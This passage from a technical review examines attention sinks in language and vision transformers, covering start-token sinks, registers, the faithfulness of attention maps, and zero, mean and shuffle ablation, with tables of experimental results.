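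In an image model that Fesser and colleagues trained, about a quarter of the sinks fitted neither label. Their value vectors were between 0.2 and 0.5 times the usual length.

They then intervened on both types of sink in pretrained image models and measured the effect on the patches' hidden states in the last layer. The right-hand column of the table shows the result to expect, based on the synthetic task, if a sink broadcasts image-specific content.

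| Intervention on the sink | Resting sinks | Broadcasting sinks | If the content were image-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero its value vector | Little change | Large change | Large change |
| Insert a sink's value vector from another image | Little change | Fairly small change | Outputs shift towards the other image's content |
| Insert an ordinary token's value vector | Much larger change | Large change | Large change |
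| Remove attention to it and rescale the rest | Much larger change | Large change | Large change |

Zeroing the value vector separates resting from broadcast because it disrupts only broadcast, whereas removing the attention disrupts both. The swap between images shows that the broadcasting sinks sent much the same vector for every image. Replacing that vector with the head's average sink value also had a fairly small effect. These heads therefore depended on the vector's presence but little on its specific content.

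These results are a reason to be careful with the word "broadcast", which suggests a message. The sink carried information in the synthetic task because the task was impossible otherwise, but in the pretrained heads it worked more like a learned constant. It may still have had a small image-specific part, since swapping in another image's vector changed the outputs somewhat. The result covers only the heads that Fesser and colleagues tested.

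### The first token of a language model

Because a fixed start token in a causal language model can attend only to itself, its hidden state is the same for every prompt. It therefore has one constant value vector $c$ in each head, and the head's output at a later position $i$ is

$$o_i = a_{i1}\, c + \sum_{j=2}^{i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weight $a_{i1}$ can still vary with the prompt, because it depends on the query at position $i$ and on the competing keys. Any information in the first term comes from this variation.

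The start token's hidden state is the same for every prompt, which limits what some experiments can show. Replacing it with the state from another prompt has no effect, so that test can't detect any function here, although it is very useful on an image model. Damage from zeroing the start token can't be due to lost information about the prompt. An attribution method that gives the start token most of the credit for an answer is crediting a state that doesn't depend on the prompt.

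Without a start token, the first position holds an ordinary word, and its hidden state could contain information about that word. To examine this, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed the start token from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Even then, the hidden states at the first position pointed in almost the same direction within two layers, whatever the text.

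The constant is often small. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token of Llama 3 8B has a hidden state with a much larger norm than those of other tokens, but key and value vectors with much smaller norms. Its key attracts attention because it points in a direction close to that of most queries. A hidden state with a large norm therefore doesn't show that a token contributes much to the attention output.

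A head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise rests on the start token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an if-else statement. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head makes a large update when it attends to the apostrophe and almost none when it rests on the start token.

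### Position or identity

A start token has its own embedding and comes first in the text. Removing it, so that the text begins with an ordinary word, shows which of these a model relies on. Barbero and colleagues did this with models of about 120 million parameters that they trained themselves, and Peng and colleagues did it with released models. Both measured the sink rate, the percentage of heads whose attention to the first position exceeds 0.3. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

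| Model | Sink rate with start token | Sink rate without | Loss with | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained without a fixed start token | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Small model, trained with the start token always first | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.69% | 89.40% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.45% | 1.87% | 2.44 | 2.39 |

The first small model forms its sink at whatever token comes first. The second depends on the start token's identity, and without that token the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 130. Llama 3.1 8B uses both position and identity. From the third layer on, its sink rate is 95.39% with the start token and 95.35% without it, so identity matters in the first two layers and later layers rely on position. Averaging the sink rate over all layers would hide this difference between early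 and later layers.

Mistral is unusual because its sink disappears almost completely, as in the second small model, but its predictions get slightly better. Losing the sink therefore can't be the whole reason the small model collapsed. That model was never trained on inputs without the start token, and it may have collapsed because it couldn't handle one. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's behaviour to sliding-window attention. In long texts the first token falls outside the window, so the model learns other ways to deactivate a head. They didn't train matched models to test this explanation, and their evaluation texts had at most 64 tokens.

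How could Llama recognise the first position without a start token? Peng and colleagues point to the causal mask again. A later position averages the value vectors of several tokens, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter result. In their simplified model, all value vectors have length 1 and share a common direction to a degree $\alpha$. The expected squared length of a head's output is then

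$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j a_{ij}^2$$

The first position has a single attention weight of 1, so its result is always 1. With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, a position that attends evenly to ten tokens gets only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The measured average length of the attention output also falls in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B without a start token, from 0.87 at the first position to 0.63 at the seventeenth. Feed-forward blocks can amplify this difference into the large, stable hidden state that later heads can easily detect.

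### The sink circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 forms its sink in another way. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced it in the 124-million-parameter version, which adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding and a learned bias to each query and key. Writing $b_Q$ and $b_K$ for the biases, the score before scaling splits into four terms:

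$$s_{ij} = (x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K) + (x_iW_Q)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(x_jW_K) + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

The third term depends only on the token that receives attention. If it is large for some position $j$, every other position attends more to $j$, whatever its own content. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that it is exceptionally large for the first position. The first feed-forward block makes a few coordinates of that position's vector very large, and the query bias, acting through the key matrix, responds most strongly to those coordinates.

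They tested each step on 300 inputs of 40 tokens, split equally among film reviews, mathematics problems and program code. In the unmodified model, tokens in the second half of the input gave the first position 56.3% of their attention, averaged over the heads of most layers. The table shows the percentage of that attention that remained after each change.

| Change | Attention remaining |
|---|---|
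| Zero the embedding of the first token | 99.7% |
| Swap the raw position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 99.0% |
| Swap their transformed position signals | 6.2% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 3.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 17.5% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 44.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 50.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three largest coordinates | 65.2% |
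| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 100.0% |

The first row shows that the token's identity hardly matters in GPT-2. The two swaps show that later layers respond to the position signal after the feed-forward block has transformed it, and the last two rows show that the effect runs partly through three particular coordinates. The circuit explains only part of the attention to the first position, since substantial attention remains after removing either the query biases or the three coordinates.

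The same circuit can't explain sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite models that form sinks without query biases, others that form them without feed-forward blocks, and others that form them without any positional encoding. The mechanism Peng and colleagues describe also can't explain sinks in the models without feed-forward blocks, because it needs those blocks for amplification. Training evidently produces sinks from whatever components an architecture provides. So a researcher who disables a sink in one model by changing a particular component can't expect the same change to work in another.

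This evidence is about how models build sinks. It doesn't establish that models share a reason for having them, although a shared reason is more likely because models produce the same pattern in such different ways.

### Why a model would form a sink

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and with enough layers or a long enough text, the tokens' hidden states can become hard to tell apart. To describe the risk, they bound how strongly a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

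$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{L}}{\partial x_i^{0}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}$$

Here $C$ limits how much a single layer can magnify a change, and $\bar a$ is the total attention that the heads give to one step of a path, plus a term for a token that keeps its own state. If all heads put 90% of their attention on the start token, the other tokens share the remaining 10%, so a path that passes through attention in two such layers has at most a hundredth of its possible strength. The bound treats attention weights as fixed, although changing a word can change them.

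The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and both predictions hold. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the sink rate in Llama 3.1 is 46% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% for the 70-billion and 78% for the 405-billion. Among small models trained on the same total amount of text, those trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sink, while those trained on longer sequences had much stronger ones. The comparison of small models is better evidence because the three Llama models differ in many ways besides size.

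Barbero and colleagues also changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread further through Gemma 7B when they removed the start token. This result is harder to interpret because removing the start token also gives the model an unfamiliar input, which alone could disturb its attention.

A second explanation is that a sink acts as an implicit bias. Gu and colleagues report that the first token behaves like a bias in the keys: it absorbs attention without contributing to the values. If its value vector is exactly zero, the head's output becomes

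$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j\ge 2} e^{s_{ij}} v_j}{e^{s_{i1}} + \sum_{m\ge 2} e^{s_{im}}}$$

This is the formula for the learned bias in OpenAI's two open models, with the fixed $b$ replaced by a score $s_{i1}$ that can vary with the query. A resting sink thus lets a standard head output almost nothing, as the learned bias does by design in those models. If $c$ isn't zero, the head also adds a constant vector, scaled by the attention to the sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues describe related work by Sun and others, in which a few very large, nearly constant coordinates act as bias terms that the model needs.

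The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing the softmax. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, whose weights needn't sum to one, no sinks appeared. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models need sinks for certain tasks that depend on a trigger. A sink seems to be necessary only when a head has no other way to stay inactive. Peng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model whose heads had a learned gate on their output. It had a sink rate of 0.5%, compared with 54% for the ordinary version, and a higher average score on five benchmarks (54.6% against 52.3%).

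The third explanation is that sinks serve as reference points. In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) compare a sink to the origin of a map, a stable point that other tokens can use to establish their relations to each other. They distinguish models with one central reference point, such as Llama, from models that spread this function over several tokens, such as Alibaba's Qwen. They trace the first token's role as a sink to rotary position encoding, a common method that rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. The first token has position zero, so it is not rotated.

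The lack of rotation can't by itself make the first token special. With rotary encoding, position affects an attention score only through the distance between two tokens, so rotating every position by the same extra angle would change nothing. The causal mask is a better explanation, and the presence of sinks in models without positional encoding supports it.

Ruscio and colleagues also report that attention matrices differ from random ones within the first eight training steps, and take this as a sign that reference points form before language learning. But a matrix can differ from a random one without containing a sink. In Barbero and colleagues' experiments, sinks were absent at first and grew during training.

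The first two explanations are compatible, since one describes the effect on the network and the other describes the calculation in a single head. A resting head limits mixing by putting its attention on something that adds nothing. A head that broadcasts a constant also limits mixing, because the constant contains no information about other tokens, and adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between them unchanged. The over-mixing explanation therefore doesn't predict whether a sink's value vector will be short or long, and evidence for it can't establish whether a particular head is resting.

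The weak form of the reference-point explanation, in which the sink is a stable target that queries can find, is compatible with both. In the stronger form, other tokens receive positional information from the sink, which requires a value vector long enough to affect them. A single head can't rest on the first token and receive this information from it in the same update, but one head can rest on it while another reads from it. The start token would then be overloaded even though its hidden state never changes. This division would also fit the result that replacing the start token's embedding removes 40% of the absolute-position signal at the earliest positions, in models where much of the attention to that token delivers very little.

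## Class tokens and registers in image models

An image transformer uses bidirectional attention, so its class token can gather information from every patch in every layer. Researchers often take the last layer's attention from the class token to the patches, average it over heads, and plot it on the patch grid to see which parts of a picture the model relied on. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes the weights in such a map as each patch's relative importance. The practice spread after 2021, when Caron and others introduced DINO, an image model trained without labels. Its attention maps often outlined the main object.

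### The patch integration assumption

This reading treats the class token's output as a weighted average of the patches:

$$o_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{patches}} a_i v_i$$

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the patch integration assumption. For the weights to show which parts of the image mattered, three conditions must hold:

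- **Only patches contribute much.** The class token can also attend to itself and to registers, and the residual connection adds its state from the previous layer.
- **Attention weights track contributions.** If value vectors differ greatly in length, a patch with a large weight may add very little, as BERT's separators do.
- **Each patch still represents its own region.** *SAP-ViT* (2026) points out that attention mixes the patches in every layer, so a patch's last state may contain information from several parts of the image.

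The map can be misinterpreted even when the formula is exactly right. Suppose a patch of empty sky picks up information about an aeroplane in the middle layers, and the class token reads it from there. The map correctly highlights the sky patch, but the information came from the patches that show the aeroplane.

### High-norm patches and the origin of registers

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, the successor to DINO. DINOv2 did well at dense tasks such as segmentation and depth estimation, which require a prediction for every part of an image. But it did surprisingly badly with LOST, a method that uses a model's patch features to find objects without labels. Its attention maps also had bright spots on empty background.

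The patches at these spots had hidden states with about ten times the usual norm. In DINOv2-G, 2.37% of patches exceeded the cutoff Darcet and colleagues chose. The high norms appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They occurred mostly where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, as in a plain background.

Darcet and colleagues then trained linear probes to find out what information these patches contained. For the classification probes, they represented each image by a single patch chosen at random, either ordinary or high-norm.

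| Probe on DINOv2-G | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch's position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Patch's pixels, reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft models, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Bird species, accuracy | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Car models, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

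The high-norm patches contained less information about their own location and pixels than other patches did, and more about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues hypothesised that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes are good evidence that these patches store global information, but they can't show that later layers retrieve it.

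The ImageNet row also raises a problem for ordinary patches. Each covers a tiny part of the picture, but the state of a single patch was enough to identify the right class out of a thousand for about two thirds of the images. Some of those patches lay on the object, but the states of many probably contained information from elsewhere in the picture.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments and found a larger gap on ImageNet, with 50.0% accuracy for ordinary patches of DINOv2-G and 68.3% for high-norm ones. They also found gaps of about ten points in two smaller models from other families, so high-norm patches aren't limited to very large models. In PVT-b2, however, which reduces the resolution of its patch grid in stages, high-norm patches were worse for classification than ordinary ones, at 63.5% against 69.3%.

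Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that a patch in DINOv2-L could dominate the attention map without having a high norm. This can happen because the model rescales each hidden state before a head computes its key, which removes most differences in length. When *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* swapped the directions of keys between sinks and ordinary patches in a DINOv2 model, 99% of the attention moved with them. Swapping the keys' lengths moved less than 2%. A high norm is therefore a useful sign of an unusual patch, but it doesn't explain why the patch receives attention.

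### Do models need the patches that stand out?

High attention to an image patch doesn't establish that the model depends on that patch. In the last layer of CLIP, the class token attends to a handful of patches 56.5 times as much as to regular ones. The blog post *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* reports that zeroing two, four or eight of these patches left accuracy between 54.0% and 54.7%, compared with 54.2% for the unmodified model. It concludes that these patches only absorb surplus attention.

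In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP. They traced its high-norm patches to a small set of neurons in the feed-forward blocks. When they silenced these neurons, no high-norm patches formed, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%.

An experiment in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) may reconcile the two results. Masking the strongest sinks in CLIP's middle layers caused other patches to develop high norms and become sinks instead. The model may therefore need some patches in this role, but not any particular ones. The three experiments used different models and interventions, though, so this is only a plausible explanation.

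### Moving the function into registers

Darcet and colleagues objected only to where the model stored global information, because a patch that holds a summary of the image loses its local information. They added registers where the model could store the global information instead. Burtsev and others had added similar memory tokens to translation models in 2020.

When Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III (which learns from labelled images) with registers, the high norms disappeared from the patches in all three. The information stored in those patches moved to the registers. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a probe on high-norm patches identified aircraft with 73.3% accuracy. In a model with one register, a probe on the register reached 71.1%. Probes on ordinary patches reached about 15% in both models.

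Jiang and colleagues got the same effect without retraining. They added a blank token to a trained model and redirected the responsible neurons' activations to it. The high norms moved to the new token, and probes on the new token and on the original high-norm patches were both 84.5% accurate on ImageNet.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) decomposed the registers' states in a small DINOv2 model into features. Many of these seemed to represent high-level concepts, but removing the five most active features did hardly more damage than removing the five least active.

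Adding registers made attention maps much cleaner, and many researchers concluded that the maps were also more informative. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025), for instance, describes registers as an effective solution that makes the maps more interpretable.

### How much the class token takes from registers

A model with registers has a second group of tokens from which the class token can read:

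$$o_{\text{cls}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{patches}} a_i v_i}_{\text{patch part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{\text{register part}}$$

The attention map shows only the weights in the patch part. To find out how much of the output this part accounts for, Lappe and Giese ran the four released DINOv2 models with registers (21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters) on photographs from the COCO dataset. They left out the residual connection, which they examined separately.

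The first measurement was the class token's total attention to each group of tokens in the last layer, averaged over heads. In the small and base models, most of it went to the patches. In the large and giant models, more went to the registers. The giant model also varied a lot between images. In some, the class token attended mainly to patches, and in others it gave them almost no attention.

This split alone doesn't show what the registers contribute, because they could be rest positions with short value vectors or repeat what the patches already provide. Lappe and Giese therefore set the last layer's attention to each group to zero in turn and compared the resulting outputs with the original.

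For the comparison they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors arrange the same images in the same way. Let $X$ hold the full outputs, with one row per image, and $Y$ the restricted outputs, both with their means subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}}$$

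The matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of images, so CKA is high if images that are similar by one measure are also similar by the other. CKA equals 1 if the two sets of dot products differ only in overall scale.

The patch part can contribute to the output and still have little influence on the result. Suppose that, for four images, the patch part is +1, +1, −1 and −1 on one coordinate, and the register part is +3, −3, +3 and −3 on another. CKA with the full output is then 0.11 for the patch part and 0.99 for the register part. An attention map could correctly show which patches produced the +1s and −1s, but the registers would still almost entirely determine which images the model treats as similar.

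In the small and base models, the patch-based output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match broke down as models got larger, and in the giant model the register-based output was closer to the full one. Lappe and Giese found the same pattern with ImageNet photographs.

The CKA result also rules out the harmless explanation that registers add the same vector to every image. Subtracting the mean would remove such a vector, and the patch-based output would match perfectly. The register part must therefore vary between images, either because the registers' contents vary or because the attention to them does. Researchers disagree about how far high-norm tokens depend on the image. The broadcasting sinks that Fesser and colleagues tested in pretrained image models behaved more like constants, but that experiment measured what patches received, not what the class token received.

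Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full outputs, using one image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then tested it on patch-based or register-based outputs for new images. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the classifier's top five. The classifier did poorly on patch-based outputs from the two larger models.

This is weaker evidence than the CKA result. The classifier was trained on outputs that included the register part, so removing that part may have produced vectors unlike any in its training data, a problem Li and Janson call spoofing. The patch part may contain class information in a form this classifier couldn't use. Training a second classifier on patch-based outputs would show whether it does.

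### Why a cleaner map can be less faithful

For one image, Lappe and Giese plotted the giant model's attention map with and without registers, and the map with registers was visibly cleaner. They then computed the cosine similarity between the patch part of the attention step's output, which this map describes, and the full output. It was −0.0092, which means the two vectors were nearly perpendicular, whereas vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1.

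A cosine near zero can arise in two ways. If the patch part is (1, 0) and the register part is (−1, 3), the sum is (0, 3), because the registers cancel what the patches add. If the patch part is (0.1, 0) and the register part is (0, 5), the sum is (0.1, 5), and the patches are too weak to matter much. The cosine doesn't distinguish these cases, but in both the map describes a vector that gives almost no information about the full output's direction. Lappe and Giese chose a striking example, and they note that the disconnect isn't this large for every image.

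Registers can make an attention map cleaner without making the class token rely more on the visible object. Suppose that in a model without registers, the class token gives 60% of its attention to three background patches that store global information and 40% to patches on a dog. The map has three bright spots and a faint dog. In a model with registers, the 60% goes to the registers, which have no position in the image, so the map shows only the dog. The second map looks better, but only the first shows that most of the attention went elsewhere.

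Plotting software makes this worse when it rescales the map, as it usually does, so that the brightest patch is white. The dog then looks the same whether the patches received 40% of the attention or 4%. A researcher who plots such a map should therefore also report the total attention to registers for each image, because that total varies a lot between images in the giant model.

### The class token as its own register

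Removing registers doesn't restore the patch integration assumption, because the class token can store global information in its own hidden state. With the residual connection included, the last layer's output is

$$o_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{patches}} a_i v_i + a_{\text{cls}}\, v_{\text{cls}} + o_{\text{cls}}^{\text{prev}}$$

where $o_{\text{cls}}^{\text{prev}}$ is the class token's state from the layer before. This last term has no attention weight, so it can't appear on an attention map. But the model can learn to make it large compared with what attention adds, which has much the same effect as attending heavily to a register.

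Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the patch term and the previous state in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. Both terms were substantial in the three smaller models, but the previous state dominated in the giant model. The class token's direction also changed sharply in the last layer of the smaller models, while in the giant model it was already close to final one layer earlier.

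Comparing lengths isn't enough to determine how much the previous state matters, so Lappe and Giese repeated the CKA comparison. In the larger models, the patch term again did not match the full output. The class token in these models therefore serves both as a storage token in the middle layers and as the token from which users read the final result.

The patches still matter in the giant model, because all information about the image enters through them. Most of the information the output depends on reaches the class token before the last layer, so an attention map of that layer shows only the final corrections. Tracing the output back to the image would require following attention through all the layers.

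Lappe and Giese suggest that the largest models have more capacity than they need and so finish their summary early. This would explain the attention to registers and the reliance on the previous state. But they didn't test this directly, and the four models differ in depth, width and number of heads.

### Should image models do without registers?

Lappe and Giese recommend that future models have neither registers nor a class token in the hidden layers, so that the patches alone determine the output. The main cost would be the improvement that registers bring on dense tasks. Darcet and colleagues measured it by training each model with and without them:

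| Model | Segmentation score | Depth error (lower is better) | Objects found by LOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3% → 55.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8% → 37.1% |
| DeiT-III | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7% → 27.1% |

Segmentation improved slightly, and DeiT-III's depth estimates didn't improve. Object discovery improved a great deal in two of the models, probably because LOST depends directly on smooth patch features. On ImageNet classification, Baxevanakis and colleagues found gains of 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points across the four sizes of DINOv2.

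These results don't contradict Lappe and Giese, because the results measure the quality of the patch features, not whether the class token uses them. Registers have no obvious drawback for someone who needs only patch features, but better patch features are little help in explaining the class token's output if that output depends mainly on other tokens.

Other methods may provide the dense-task gains without trained registers. Jiang and colleagues added a blank token to an already trained DINOv2-L and raised its segmentation score from 48.2 to 49.1, the same score as the version trained with registers. But the class token can also attend to the blank token, so this probably doesn't restore the patch integration assumption.

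*DINOv3* (2025) tested two changes to the attention mechanism in a 7-billion-parameter model. A learned attention bias left some high-norm patches, and a learned vector added to the attention output removed the clear outliers but raised norms generally. Lappe and Giese favour a method by Wang and others that trains patches to resemble their neighbours. This method needs no extra tokens and does well on dense tasks, but Wang and others tested it only by fine-tuning an existing model.

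Dropping the class token is easier. Some models average the final patch states $x_i$ and apply a linear classifier to the result, so the score for class $c$ (leaving out a constant) is

$$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c \cdot x_i$$

where $w_c$ is the classifier's weight vector for that class. Every patch then has an exact share of the score, and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) plots these shares as a heatmap for each class. This guarantees that only patches contribute directly to the output.

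Removing the class token may make a patch less likely to represent its own region. SigLIP, an image model trained with text, as CLIP is, has no class token. According to the blog post *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, it has the strongest attention sinks of the five model families studied. These sinks are four fixed patches in one corner that receive up to 353 times the attention of a typical patch. The post attributes this to the lack of a class token that could absorb the attention.

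In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) tested more directly whether patches represent their own regions. For images with one labelled object, they checked how often the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the object. It did for 42.7% of images with a standard image transformer and 41.5% with a version that had registers. For OpenCLIP, the figures were 39.8% and 37.6%. Registers removed the high norms but didn't make the most similar patch more likely to lie inside the box.

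Shi and colleagues also masked patches of the input image. Masking more than half of them, starting with those most similar to the class token, didn't reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it slightly, but masking the least similar patches reduced it sharply. Background patches had probably taken up information about the object during processing, which would explain why their final states resembled the class token even though the model didn't need their pixels.

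Shi and colleagues kept information local by limiting attention in every layer of a small model to nearby patches. The most similar patch then lay on the object in 59.8% of images instead of 50.1%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. They had more success building the class token only from selected patches, which improved results on 12 benchmarks. In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026), Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues keep both class tokens and patch tokens but process them separately.

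The case for removing registers is therefore incomplete. Removing only the registers would leave the residual connection and the mixing of patches in place, and in DINOv2 it would bring back the high-norm patches. Lappe and Giese acknowledge that nobody has yet compared two models of equal complexity, one forced to satisfy the patch integration assumption and one with registers. That comparison would show how much accuracy, if any, a model loses when its attention map is made faithful.

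## Presence or content: what happens when register tokens are removed

Researchers added registers to image models so that global information would stop taking over background patches, and probes do find such information in the registers. Probing doesn't show whether the model needs that information, so a natural test is to remove the registers and see what fails. When Parodi and colleagues set the four registers of a small DINOv3 model to zero, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.4%. When they gave each image the registers of a different image instead, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. The first result seems to show that the model needs the information in its registers and the second that it doesn't, though the experiments differed only in what replaced the registers.

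### What each replacement keeps

It helps to split a register's state at some layer into two parts:

$$r(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state over many images, and $\delta(x)$ is the difference between the state for image $x$ and that average. Suppose a register has only two dimensions, and its state is (10, 1) for half of all images and (10, −1) for the rest. Then $\mu$ is (10, 0), and $\delta(x)$ is (0, 1) or (0, −1). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses the same decomposition for a head's output.

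| Ablation | What goes in | In the example | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | (0, 0) | Both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ |
| Mean | $\mu$ | (10, 0) | $\delta(x)$ |
| Matched noise | $\mu$ plus random noise with the variance of $\delta$ | (10, 0.7), say | $\delta(x)$, but not its typical size |
| Shuffle | The state from another image, $\mu + \delta(x')$ | (10, 1) or (10, −1) | The link between the state and image $x$ |

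All four ablations remove the information about $x$, but only zero ablation also removes the part that every image shares. In the example, (0, 0) is ten units away from any state the model normally has at that position. The mean, (10, 0), never occurs either, but it is only one unit away from a state that does.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and shuffle ablation delete what varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what is constant. If a researcher computed the mean $\mu$ from pictures of dogs alone, "dog" would be part of $\mu$, and mean ablation could not show that the model needs it.

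Mean and shuffle ablation can also give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while shuffle ablation averages the effects of many different insertions. Suppose a later layer in the example responds to the square of the second coordinate, which is 1 for every real state and 0 for the mean. Mean ablation then does damage and shuffling does none, although the model uses nothing that differs between images.

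Many studies of language models add noise to the existing state, which leaves some of its information in place. Li and Janson class this as partial ablation because the result still depends on the input. The matched noise in the table instead replaces the state entirely.

### Why zero is an unfamiliar state

In these image models, a layer normalises each hidden state before its attention heads use it:

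$$\text{LN}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r - \bar r}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(r) + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

The model subtracts the average coordinate $\bar r$, divides by the spread of the coordinates, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. A tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With 384 dimensions, practically any state has a length of about $\sqrt{384} \approx 19.6$ after the division, whatever its original length, but a vector of zeros keeps length 0. The heads then compute the token's key and value vector from $\beta$ alone, so four zeroed registers all have identical keys and identical value vectors, which the later layers were not trained to handle.

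Zero is sometimes a plausible replacement value. An attention head at rest adds almost nothing to the hidden state, so zeroing its output reproduces a state that occurs in normal operation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage than means in convolutional networks, an older type of image model, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. This may be because units in such networks are often at zero. Whether a replacement is plausible therefore depends on the component's normal states, which researchers have to check for each component.

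For language models, some evidence favors replacing a component's state with the best constant. Li and Janson compared several replacements against counterfactual ablation, which takes the state from a nearly identical prompt that differs only in the detail under study, such as the names. Counterfactual ablation is usually impossible outside artificial tasks, but where it is possible, it changes little besides that detail. The ranking of components by zero ablation had a correlation of 0.590 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.825 for the mean, 0.828 for shuffling, and 0.907 for the best constant.

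Researchers still use zeros, partly because they are simple and partly because the alternatives can be uninformative. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used zeros and treated a large effect only as evidence that the model fails when the heads are completely removed. Li and Subramani used zeros for their main experiments, then repeated the experiments with means as a check.

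### The register experiment

Parodi and colleagues compared three models: DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, which also has four. They used a small version (21 million parameters) and a base version (86 million) of each. The models' own weights stayed fixed, and the researchers measured what one can do with the final states:

- **Classification:** a linear classifier reads the class token and picks one of 1,000 ImageNet classes.
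- **Retrieval:** given one altered view of an image, find the other view of it among 2,000 images.
- **Correspondence:** match each patch to the patch that shows the same spot in a second view.
- **Segmentation:** a linear classifier labels each patch with one of 21 categories.

Both interventions replaced the registers after every block from block 1 onwards. A register can pass on information about an image only by taking it up in one layer and delivering it in a later one, so almost nothing about the image can travel through a register that is overwritten with a constant after each block. The shuffle is just as strict because it draws new donor images at every layer. A register may hold the state from a picture of a boat at layer 5 and from a picture of a bird at layer 6.

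The table gives the results for the small models. The last column shows the average cosine similarity between a patch's final states with and without the intervention.

| Model and replacement | Classification | Correspondence | Segmentation | Patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers, unmodified | 67.3% | 69.1% | 71.3% | 1.000 |
| Zero | 48.4% | 64.3% | 61.7% | 0.605 |
| Mean | 67.0% | 68.8% | 71.6% | 0.959 |
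| Matched noise | 67.0% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 0.955 |
| Shuffle | 67.8% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 0.952 |
| DINOv3, unmodified | 62.0% | 78.9% | 78.5% | 1.000 |
| Zero | 25.4% | 57.8% | 47.6% | 0.584 |
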